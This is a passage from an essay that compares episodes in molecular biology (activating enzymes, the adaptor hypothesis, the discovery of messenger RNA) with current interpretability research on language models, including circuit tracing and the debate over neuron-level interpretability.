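Mahlon Hoagland joined the group at the end of 1953, after a year with the biochemist Fritz Lipmann. Lipmann had long suspected that cells activate amino acids before joining them, which means attaching each one to a group that makes it ready to react. Hoagland brought with him a technique from Lipmann's laboratory that could test this. The reaction he had in mind was

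amino acid + ATP ⇌ amino acid–AMP + pyrophosphate

When an amino acid reacts with ATP, one of ATP's three phosphates stays with the amino acid as part of AMP, and the other two come off together as pyrophosphate. The activated amino acid was hard to detect directly, but the reaction runs in both directions. If radioactive pyrophosphate is present, the reverse reaction builds it into ATP. Hoagland therefore looked for radioactive ATP and found that its formation depended on amino acids. In a second test he added hydroxylamine, which traps activated amino acids by reacting with them. He reported the result in early 1955, and the group soon had evidence that different amino acids have different activating enzymes.

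Late that year Zamecnik tested whether his extract made RNA, because several biologists had found signs that cells make protein and RNA together. He added radioactive ATP, which would make any new RNA radioactive. In a parallel experiment he used ordinary ATP and radioactive leucine, an amino acid. The RNA from this second experiment was radioactive, which was unexpected because RNA contains no amino acids.

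The leucine had attached to a small RNA in the clear liquid, which the group named soluble RNA. Biochemists knew that the liquid contained roughly a tenth of the cell's RNA, but they thought RNA did its work in the microsomes. Hoagland then loaded soluble RNA with radioactive amino acids, purified it, and mixed it with microsomes and a large excess of ordinary amino acids. Most of the radioactivity soon moved into protein. If the radioactive amino acids had first come loose and mixed with a hundred times as many ordinary ones, only about one in a hundred of those entering the protein would have been radioactive, and most of the radioactivity would have stayed in the liquid. The amino acids must therefore have gone from the RNA into the protein without becoming free. An enzyme that destroys RNA blocked the loading but not the activation, so these were separate steps.

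In *Toward a History of Epistemic Things*, his 1997 book about this laboratory, Rheinberger argues that researchers at the edge of what is known seldom test clear hypotheses. Instead, they build experimental systems, arrangements of materials, instruments and procedures with which they can answer questions nobody yet knows how to ask. The rat-liver extract fits this description well. Zamecnik started it to study cancer, but used it to learn about energy, then about activating enzymes, then about an RNA that no theory of his had included. For several years, researchers regarded the same liquid simply as what was left in the tube after centrifuging. After 1954 they saw it as a set of activating enzymes, and after 1956 also as the source of soluble RNA.

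Many experimental systems produce no surprises, and historians write few books about them, so Zamecnik's success doesn't show that a laboratory should build a good system and wait. But others could copy two things that helped him. He could separate the extract into parts and recombine them, which let him trace each surprise to a particular part. He also put a radioactive label where he had no particular reason to expect a result.

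### The adaptor on paper

Crick predicted the same molecule by working out what was wrong with Gamow's holes. Valine, leucine and isoleucine have small, oily side chains that differ only slightly in shape. A template that sorted amino acids by fit would need surfaces that fit one of them but not the other two. Crick (1955) asked "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces" in *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, his note to the Tie Club. He saw none on a nucleic acid, whose only specific feature was its pattern of hydrogen bonds.

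Crick reasoned that if an amino acid cannot recognise its place on the template, another molecule must do so, and that it should do this by hydrogen bonding. He proposed that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor, which then pairs with the right stretch of nucleic acid. In the simplest version, there would be twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes. He also considered the possibilities that an amino acid might have more than one adaptor and that the code would need a signal for the end of a chain. He suggested that nobody had seen an adaptor carrying an amino acid because such molecules would be scarce compared with the free amino acids in a cell.

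This argument was much better than the ones that produced the number 20, because it started from the chemistry of the side chains and would have held even if a twenty-first amino acid had been discovered. Crick did not specify how the amino acid leaves its adaptor, or whether the template was DNA or RNA.

Brenner named the adaptor hypothesis, and after he moved to Cambridge in 1956 he and Crick talked nearly every day. *From 'mad sessions' to a molecular bio revolution* (Cobb, 2026) describes their rule that either could say whatever came into his head, and the other was expected to attack it. Crick presented much of what they worked out in a lecture at University College London on 19 September 1957.

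One of the lecture's two general principles, the sequence hypothesis, is that only the order of bases in a piece of nucleic acid matters, and that this order is a code for the order of amino acids in a protein. Crick also thought it likely that the amino acid chain then folds by itself. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, uses the name "sequence hypothesis" for this idea about folding, but Crick later used it for the idea about base order.

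The other principle was the central dogma, which Crick had written down a year earlier in a two-page typescript, *Ideas on protein synthesis (Oct. 1956)*. It holds that once information has got into a protein, it cannot get out again. Crick used "information" to mean only the order of the bases or amino acids. There are nine conceivable transfers (3 × 3) among DNA, RNA and protein, which Crick sorted as follows.

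| From | To DNA | To RNA | To protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | happens when genes are copied | happens in protein synthesis | possible, but no evidence |
| RNA | possible, but no evidence | happens in some viruses | happens in protein synthesis |
| Protein | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The dogma is the bottom row. Many textbooks give it as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", a version Watson helped to spread in 1965. Because of that version, *Nature* announced in 1970 that the dogma had been reversed, after two biologists discovered an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Crick replied, rather irritably, that he had never called that transfer impossible. He conceded that "dogma" was the wrong word for an idea with almost no direct evidence behind it. He had thought the word meant a grand hypothesis, until Jacques Monod told him it meant something one may not doubt.

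The claim has held up, although the evidence for it in 1957 was negligible by Crick's own account. Its advantage over the coding schemes was that it did not depend on parts of the cell that nobody had found yet. Crick argued only that no known chemistry could read a protein's sequence back into a nucleic acid. Fry, too, exempts several broad principles like this one from his rule that theories of cell machinery fail. He treats the adaptor hypothesis as a rare exception among detailed theories.

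### Whether the two lines met

Biochemists in Boston and theorists in Cambridge had described the same molecule without knowing of each other's work. Darden and Craver, in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, see the episode as two fields closing the gaps in one mechanism. According to Darden, the fields reasoned in opposite directions and met at RNA. Biochemists worked backward from the end product, a chain held together by strong bonds. Forming those bonds takes energy, so the step before must involve an energy-rich intermediate, and before that there must be free amino acids. Their standard outline of a synthesis included reactants, energy and enzymes, but nothing that puts the reactants in order. Molecular biologists worked forward from the double helix, asking what its sequence could do next, so they thought about order from the beginning but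 had little to say about energy.

This account of the logic is convincing, and it explains why neither group could have finished alone. Darden presents the strategies as advice drawn with hindsight, whether or not anyone followed them at the time, and the history is less tidy. In February 1956 Crick presented the adaptor to the Biochemical Society in London. Brenner recalled 58 years later that biochemists there called it ridiculous, because if twenty such enzymes existed they would already have found them. Hoagland had published evidence of the first ones a year before the meeting. In June 1956 Crick and Zamecnik attended the same conference in New Hampshire, but Zamecnik left before Crick spoke, and Crick either missed Zamecnik's talk or did not see what it implied. Hoagland first heard of the adaptor at the end of 1956, when Watson visited his laboratory. He was annoyed to have a visitor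 explain his own result to him, but he saw at once that Watson was right.

Fry concludes that the correct prediction contributed almost nothing to the discovery. He counted 54 citations of Crick's 1955 note in 65 years, most of them in reviews, against 414 for Hoagland's short report of the same year. Citations are a crude measure here, because few people could cite an unpublished note addressed to a private club, and nobody needed to once the idea was in textbooks. But Fry also found no record of anyone trying to test the adaptor hypothesis, while other laboratories quickly repeated and extended Hoagland's work. Hoagland himself later wrote that the theory had neither replaced the experiments nor guided them.

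The theory did guide some experiments after the two sides had met, but it guided them badly. Crick expected an adaptor to be about three bases long, and estimates at the time put soluble RNA at about sixty. When he learned of it in January 1957, he decided that it was too big to get into the microsomes and must be raw material, which the activating enzymes cut into small adaptors. Hoagland spent time in Cambridge pursuing the idea, and the Boston laboratory searched until 1959 for pieces that did not exist. Zamecnik had pointed out that an enzyme could hardly tell twenty adaptors apart if each was only three bases long, which was a good reason for them to be larger. By December 1959, Crick and Brenner were treating soluble RNA as part of the adaptor itself (*Some Footnotes on Protein Synthesis*, 1959).

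Fry's claim that nobody ever tested the hypothesis also needs qualifying. In *On the Role of Soluble Ribonucleic Acid in Coding for Amino Acids* (1962), Chapeville, Lipmann and colleagues asked whether the template recognises the amino acid or the RNA that carries it. They loaded soluble RNA with cysteine, then chemically changed the cysteine into alanine while it was still attached. In a cell-free system, the altered molecule put alanine where cysteine belonged. The ordering therefore depended on the adaptor alone, as Crick had said in the lecture that is the paper's first reference. By then, some laboratories were already calling soluble RNA by its present name, transfer RNA.

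Crick also predicted in the lecture that biologists would soon study evolution by comparing protein sequences, and this prediction had a quicker effect. Charles Sibley, a zoologist who had data on egg-white proteins from 370 species of bird, wrote to him enthusiastically, and Cobb describes a burst of activity in Sibley's laboratory that led to two papers. The prediction made data Sibley already had more valuable. Zamecnik and Hoagland also had material that the adaptor hypothesis would have made more valuable, but they did not hear about the hypothesis in time. This suggests that its low influence had less to do with its being a theory than with who heard about it.

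### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published two papers. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for finding the steps behind a language model's output, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Like the biochemists, the researchers start with the finished product, here the next word, and work back towards what produced it.

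Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one place in a network but not how those activations give rise to the next ones, so the Anthropic researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to imitate the network's neurons by predicting each neuron layer's output from a sparse list of features like an autoencoder's. Each feature reads the input to one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons and leaving the attention heads unchanged gives a replacement model, which computes with features that people can often label. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

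For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement in two ways. They record how strongly each attention head attended to each token in the original model, and hold those values fixed. Then, for each token and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original neurons' output and the transcoder's prediction. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

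The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, from the words of the prompt and from error terms. Each contribution is the strength of the source multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target. With invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive

4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature,

3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital,

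and 0.8 from error terms,

for a total of 4. "Texas" accounts for half of this, and the researcher can ask the same question about "Texas". Repeating the step back to the words of the prompt gives an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how much each part contributed to the next. The full graph is much too large to read, so the researchers prune the parts with little influence on the answer and group similar features together.

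Their best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they inserted features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

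Circuit tracing also revealed that features for possible rhymes were active in Haiku before it began a line of verse. The researchers had set out to show that the model writes rhyming verse without planning and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", the active features included "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". By Rheinberger's standard, circuit tracing is a real experimental system, because its results could contradict its builders' expectations.

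It gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. These figures are for 2025 models and methods. A low success rate is not a serious problem for a discovery tool, as long as researchers can tell when it has failed.

The error terms make this harder. They contribute to later features, but no arrows lead into them, because nobody knows how the model computed what they contain. Zamecnik's clear liquid in 1953 was similar, in that the reaction needed it for reasons he could not yet give. But he could keep dividing the liquid and find the same components each time, whereas an error term is whatever the transcoder missed on one prompt and may be a different mixture on the next. The graph also leaves out why heads attend where they do, because it holds attention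 fixed. For an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, it would show that information moved from "Orlov" to the current position, but not how the query and key matched to make the head attend to "Orlov", which is the interesting part of the mechanism.

A replacement model can also reach the right answer by a different route from the original, a problem that worried everyone who worked with cell extracts. The fact that the two models' outputs match on the prompt is not evidence against this, because the error terms force them to match. Tests in the original model, such as swapping Texas for California, serve the same purpose as the biochemists' controls, and a graph without them is only a hypothesis. Zamecnik had an easier problem, because his extract consisted of the cell's own parts, though damaged and diluted, whereas a transcoder consists of new parts trained to imitate the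 original model's parts.

### A theory of how networks learn

Interpretability also has theorists. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is already taking shape. They call it learning mechanics and hope it will be to interpretability what physics is to biology. They base their case on five kinds of result: simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width in which behaviour becomes simpler, laws that relate a model's error to its size and data, methods for choosing training settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. They see the complexity of training as the main obstacle, since nothing about the process is hidden.

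The work on training settings shows most clearly what such a theory can do. The learning rate determines how far each step of training moves the weights. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that works for a small model is wrong for a large one, and searching for a new value at full size is very expensive. Theorists wrote the learning rate as

learning rate = η₀ × widthᶜ

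and asked which exponent c would let the network go on learning new features even at infinite width. If c is −1, for example, a network 16 times as wide needs a learning rate 16 times smaller, while η₀ stays the same. When engineers scale their settings by the rules that came out of this analysis, the best η₀ hardly changes with width, and they can find it on a small, cheap model. The mathematics applies strictly to infinite networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

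Simon and colleagues also answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that most of the phenomena worth explaining are recent and that experiments are now cheap to run. Others object that solvable networks are too primitive to explain a language model, and they respond that theories of small pieces are already useful, as with the learning rate. Some people expect AI to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that a theory humans can follow would help them oversee AI in any case. The oversight argument is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on a forecast.

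Crick and Zamecnik approached one mechanism from two ends, but learning mechanics and circuit tracing address different questions. Circuit tracing examines how a trained network gets from a prompt to an answer. Learning mechanics examines how training produces the network, which is more like asking how the machinery of protein synthesis evolved than how it works. Simon and colleagues make the comparison with evolution themselves. The two fields could still connect through work on features. Interpretability researchers assume that features correspond to directions, that only a few matter for any input, that researchers can locate them in particular parts of a network, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want to derive these assumptions from the training process or find out where they fail. Theorists have also already begun trying to explain two findings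 from interpretability, induction heads and the waves in modular addition.

On Fry's evidence, practitioners ignore even a correct theory if it does not change what they do next. They adopted the rules for the learning rate because those rules saved money on the next large model. A comparable result for circuit tracing would let researchers predict how much of the error terms a larger transcoder could remove. If features are sparse in the way the method assumes, adding more of them should keep shrinking the errors. If some of what a network computes is not sparse at all, researchers need a different kind of replacement model, and with a theory they could learn this before paying to train the larger transcoder.

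## Messenger RNA: a wrong assumption about the ribosome

By 1957 biologists knew about ribosomes, the particles on which cells join amino acids, and a few knew about the adaptors that bring the amino acids there. But nearly all biologists wrongly believed that each ribosome carried its own instructions, in the RNA that makes up more than half of it. They thought that a gene made an RNA copy of itself, that the copy folded up with some proteins into a ribosome, and that the ribosome then produced only one kind of protein. Mattick and Amaral (2022), in *RNA, the Epicenter of Genetic Information*, give the slogan of the time as "one gene – one ribosome – one enzyme".

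### Why the ribosome seemed to hold the template

The belief was reasonable. In the early 1940s Jean Brachet in Belgium and Torbjörn Caspersson in Sweden independently found that cells contain more RNA when they are making more protein. Most of this RNA turned out to be in the microsomes, and radioactive amino acids appeared in protein there before they appeared anywhere else. There was also a precedent in tobacco mosaic virus, which consists of RNA wrapped in protein. In 1956 chemists showed that its RNA alone could infect a plant and direct the production of new virus. A ribosome was also a compact particle of RNA and protein, so its RNA seemed likely to direct the production of protein in a similar way.

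This evidence supported the view that cells assemble proteins on ribosomes by following instructions in RNA, but it did not show that the instructions were in the ribosome's own RNA. Biologists assumed they were because their methods detected the most abundant kinds of RNA, which left them with no other known RNA that could hold the instructions. Mattick and Amaral argue that there was so much ribosomal RNA that it hid the other kinds. Fry adds that nobody looked for a messenger in the 1950s because the idea had not occurred to anyone.

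There was already some evidence of messenger RNA. According to Cobb, researchers had discovered short-lived kinds of RNA by the end of the 1940s but did not know what they were for. In 1953 Hershey's group reported that bacteria infected with phage make a small amount of RNA very quickly.

### Three results that did not fit

In 1956 Elliot Volkin and Lazarus Astrachan, at Oak Ridge, infected *E. coli* with phage T2 and added radioactive phosphorus to mark any new RNA. The total amount of RNA hardly changed, but a small part of it quickly became radioactive and soon broke down. Its base proportions matched those of the phage's DNA, with U in place of T, rather than those of the bacterium's RNA. Volkin and Astrachan called it "DNA-like-RNA" and suggested that it might be a new kind of RNA connected with the growth of phage. But phosphorus from this RNA later turned up in phage DNA, so the RNA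 could be raw material for making DNA. Anyone who doubted that could still regard the RNA as peculiar to infected cells.

Two years later Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin in Moscow compared the nucleic acids of 19 species of bacteria. The share of G and C in the DNA ranged from about 30 per cent to more than 70 per cent. If the cell's RNA consisted of copies of its genes, the RNA's composition should have varied just as widely, but it hardly varied. Belozersky and Spirin saw a faint trend in the same direction and suggested that a small part of the RNA might vary with the DNA. Crick took the result seriously and later said that it had begun a confused phase in work on the code. But the ribosomal template could still be right if much of a bacterium's DNA did not code for protein, or if different species used different codes.

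The third result came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, where the American biochemist Arthur Pardee was working with François Jacob and Jacques Monod. They studied beta-galactosidase, an enzyme that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose. Some bacteria can pass genes to others by a kind of mating, and the three men used this to transfer a working gene for the enzyme into bacteria that lacked one. They then measured how soon the recipients began to make the enzyme. The recipients started within a few minutes and made it at the full rate almost from the beginning.

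Stable templates should have produced a slow start. Suppose the gene makes k templates a minute and each lasts τ minutes on average. After t minutes the number of templates is

N = kτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

If templates last indefinitely, this becomes N = kt, and the bacteria should make the enzyme twice as fast after ten minutes as after five. If a template lasts two minutes on average, the rate reaches 92 per cent of its final value within five minutes and then stays nearly level. The Paris results looked like the second case.

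They left open the possibility that cells build the enzyme directly on the gene, without an intermediate. Pardee and his student Monica Riley, in California, then loaded the transferred DNA with radioactive phosphorus, whose decay breaks the DNA chain. As the decay destroyed the gene, the recipients lost the ability to make the enzyme. A stable ribosome with its own template would have kept making it. So either the gene itself was the template, or it kept producing a short-lived intermediate. The Paris group called this hypothetical intermediate X. Jacob later recalled that nobody reacted when he described it at a meeting in Copenhagen in September 1959.

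### Good Friday 1960

On 15 April 1960, the day after a conference, Jacob described these experiments to Crick, Brenner and a few others in Brenner's room at King's College, Cambridge. According to the podcast Genetics Unzipped, Brenner suddenly yelped. He had realised that X could be the RNA that Volkin and Astrachan had found four years earlier. Crick saw it too, and they quickly began explaining it to Jacob.

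If X was a short-lived RNA copy of a gene, the ribosome's own RNA did not have to carry any message. A ribosome could make whatever protein the current messenger specified. Ribosomal RNA could then have nearly the same composition in every species. An infected cell could switch to phage proteins without building new ribosomes, and a newly arrived gene could reach full output in minutes.

### Old ribosomes and new RNA

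By that evening Brenner and Jacob were planning a test. Both had arranged to spend part of the summer at Caltech, where Meselson could separate heavy from light molecules by spinning them in caesium chloride. They grew *E. coli* on heavy isotopes of carbon and nitrogen, so all its ribosomes were heavy. Then they infected it with phage and moved it to ordinary, light nutrients, so any ribosomes the cells built after infection would be light. They marked the new RNA with radioactive phosphorus and the new protein with radioactive sulfur.

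| Hypothesis | New ribosomes after infection | Where new RNA should be | Where new protein should first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ribosome has its own template | yes, and light | in light ribosomes | on light ribosomes |
| Cells build phage protein directly on DNA | not needed | no firm prediction | not on ribosomes |
| A messenger carries the template to any ribosome | not needed | on heavy ribosomes | on heavy ribosomes |

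At first the ribosomes fell apart in the caesium chloride. With little time left in California, Brenner realised that the caesium was displacing the magnesium that holds a ribosome together. He and his colleagues added much more magnesium, and the ribosomes survived.

The new RNA was on the heavy ribosomes, and Brenner, Jacob and Meselson could detect no light ones. New protein appeared on the heavy ribosomes before it moved elsewhere in the cell. When the researchers lowered the magnesium again, the new RNA came away from the ribosomes, so it was not part of their structure. Together these results ruled out both rival hypotheses, at least for infected bacteria.

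Infected bacteria might still have been a special case. François Gros, James Watson and colleagues at Harvard exposed uninfected *E. coli* to a radioactive ingredient of RNA for well under a minute and found a short-lived RNA with a DNA-like composition there too. *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* reports that Watson had asked Brenner to withdraw an earlier version of his paper to give the Harvard group time for further checks. *Nature* printed the two papers together on 13 May 1961. NCCR RNA & Disease, a Swiss research network, notes that nobody received a Nobel Prize for the discovery and that other researchers also made crucial contributions. One was Sol Spiegelman, who with Benjamin Hall and Masayasu Nomura confirmed and extended Volkin and Astrachan's work.

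### What would have exposed the error sooner

By 1958, biologists had the tools to test the assumption. They had phage, radioactive phosphorus and caesium chloride gradients, and Meselson and Stahl had already used heavy isotopes to distinguish old DNA from new. Nobody applied the same method to ribosomes because most people assumed that ribosomal RNA was the template for proteins and didn't think to test it.

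It would have helped biologists to list the properties a template must have before asking which RNA it was. Jacob and Monod did this in 1961, in the review that introduced the name "messenger RNA". They required an RNA that cells make quickly and soon destroy, that is complementary to DNA, and that associates with ribosomes. Ribosomal RNA clearly meets only the last condition. Biologists in 1957 could not have known that the template was short-lived, but they could have expected its composition to follow that of the genes and its length to vary with the protein's. Ribosomal RNA comes in a few standard sizes, while proteins vary widely in length. Matthaei and Nirenberg still described ribosomal RNA as a possible messenger in March 1961.

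Biochemists would also have had a better chance of finding messenger RNA if they had measured the RNA a cell was making instead of all the RNA it contained. Suppose that half the RNA a cell makes at any moment is messenger that lasts two minutes, and half is ribosomal RNA that lasts indefinitely, in a culture that doubles every hour. The ribosomal RNA accumulates, so messenger makes up only about 2 per cent of the cell's RNA. An analysis of the whole cell would barely detect it, since changing the messenger's G and C content from 30 to 70 per cent would move the cell's average by less than one percentage point. But if the cell is exposed to a radioactive ingredient of RNA for 20 seconds, nearly half the labelled RNA is messenger.

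Finally, people had explained away each anomaly separately. Non-coding DNA could explain the Moscow result but not the speed of enzyme synthesis in Paris, and a peculiarity of phage could explain neither. A single kind of short-lived RNA explained all the anomalies. Someone who kept a list of them, with the excuse for each, might have noticed that the excuses had nothing in common. Instead, people who happened to know about different anomalies made the connection in a conversation.

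### Giving up on single neurons

For several years, most interpretability researchers also shared an assumption about which parts of a network carry meaning. They thought individual neurons were mostly the wrong unit to study. The idea grew out of the polysemantic neurons found in InceptionV1, which superposition could explain, and work on language models then seemed to confirm it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project of the same year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

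Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders to replace neurons with learned features. The replacement always left some error, and anyone who wanted to study a new model had to train another large network first. If the neurons were already usable, much of that effort was unnecessary.

In work first released in November 2025, Arora and colleagues found that some of the evidence against neurons came from measuring the wrong thing. A transformer's neuron layer takes a token's list of numbers, computes a longer list of neuron activations, and then mixes those activations into a list of the original length. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of this final list as neurons. But each entry mixes activations from the whole layer, so these comparisons had not really tested individual neurons.

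They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a public model, with a test of grammar. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. To test a proposed circuit, they kept its parts and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right verb, and the baseline is the score when every part is at its average. If the full model scores 5, the baseline is 1 and the circuit scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

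Circuits built from true neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the blended outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas and Austin example from circuit tracing and found small sets of neurons that represented the step from city to state and could change the answer. These are strong results about particular tasks, but the researchers knew in advance which behaviour they wanted to explain.

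### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a broader challenge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argued that he and his colleagues had misread their own early evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector whose signal passed into several dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit, and as far as he knows nobody has published one. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his view that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

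Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the neurons in small networks should each respond to several unrelated things, because there are too few neurons to separate them. Instead, the small networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is good evidence because the two explanations predict different results, but it concerns image classifiers.

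For language models he relied on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's positive and negative activations may have different functions, so Cammarata counted these two "poles" separately. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thought much of the apparent mixture comes from neurons extending what they already do. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

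Almost any two things are related if one is generous enough, and Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how far one looks into weak activations. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what it will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports several such tests on another Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activated it from random text 95 per cent of the time. AI agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The agents' result is more impressive, because telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

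Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, made a different change in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap asked what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but each time the neuron adds the word "John", which is part of both answers (John the Ripper and John the Evangelist). An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

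Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1 per cent figure counts what neurons add in particular cases, while Cammarata's percentages count the jobs of whole poles, so it does not correct his estimates.

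### What remains in dispute

A network might have clear neurons and still be very hard to understand, because it uses so many of them. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they examined and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested how many neurons 23 models need to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of standard models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

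The group also questioned the original figure of 92.2 per cent. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. One group, the shared expert, is always active, but the original figure left it out. With the shared expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. That is still a minority, but an explanation of one token with hundreds of thousands of parts would not help anyone understand much unless most of the parts could be grouped or ignored.

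Other researchers doubt that much has changed. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

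Not all researchers at Anthropic have returned to neurons. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, reasoning that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context. The disagreement is partly about how to count a neuron's meanings. The "John" neuron has several meanings judged by its inputs but only one judged by its output, and a researcher who wants to predict when it will fire needs to know the inputs.

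The answer may also differ between parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, but not in its neurons. She argues that compression is more necessary in that list, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers might need neurons to describe the computation in a layer and directions to describe what passes between layers.

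Directions have problems too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering direction that produced four different behaviours when he added it at four different strengths. He also found pairs of directions that each steered a model towards one task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. A direction with a fixed meaning should not behave in either way. These results weaken the argument that researchers should prefer directions to neurons because directions have more stable meanings, though they do not show that neurons are the right unit.

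Neurons have a mixed record in practical tests so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

No experiment has yet distinguished between the two views as clearly as the experiment with heavy and light ribosomes distinguished between the two accounts of the template. One might do so by taking equal numbers of neurons and learned features from the same model, fixing a short description of each in advance, and asking people or agents to predict how changing each neuron or feature will affect the model's behaviour on unfamiliar text. Arora and colleagues have made a fair comparison of circuit size, but a small circuit can still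 be hard to describe. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate. The study would at least show how much the estimate depends on who decides what counts as one job.

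## Reading the genetic code: a simple test and a genetic argument

Once biologists knew that ribosomes read messenger RNA, they could hope to learn the code by giving ribosomes RNA of known sequence and seeing what protein they made. Marshall Nirenberg, a young biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had been working towards such an experiment since 1959. He wanted to know whether a cell extract needs RNA as a template to make protein. His only genetics training was some evening courses. In an interview for the Office of NIH History's *Synthetic RNA and the Poly-U Experiments, 1959-1961*, he recalled that when he described the plan to Bruce Ames, whom he considered one of the best scientists at the NIH, Ames told him it was suicidal.

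### Twenty tubes

Nirenberg took most of his methods from Zamecnik's work on cell-free systems. Heinrich Matthaei, a German plant physiologist, joined him in 1960. They ground up *E. coli*, spun out the debris and kept the liquid, which contained ribosomes, transfer RNA and enzymes. This extract still made some protein from the bacteria's own messenger RNA, enough to hide a small effect. So they added an enzyme that destroys DNA, to stop new messenger RNA from forming, and kept the extract warm for 40 minutes while the existing messenger RNA ran out. The extract then made very little protein unless they added RNA.

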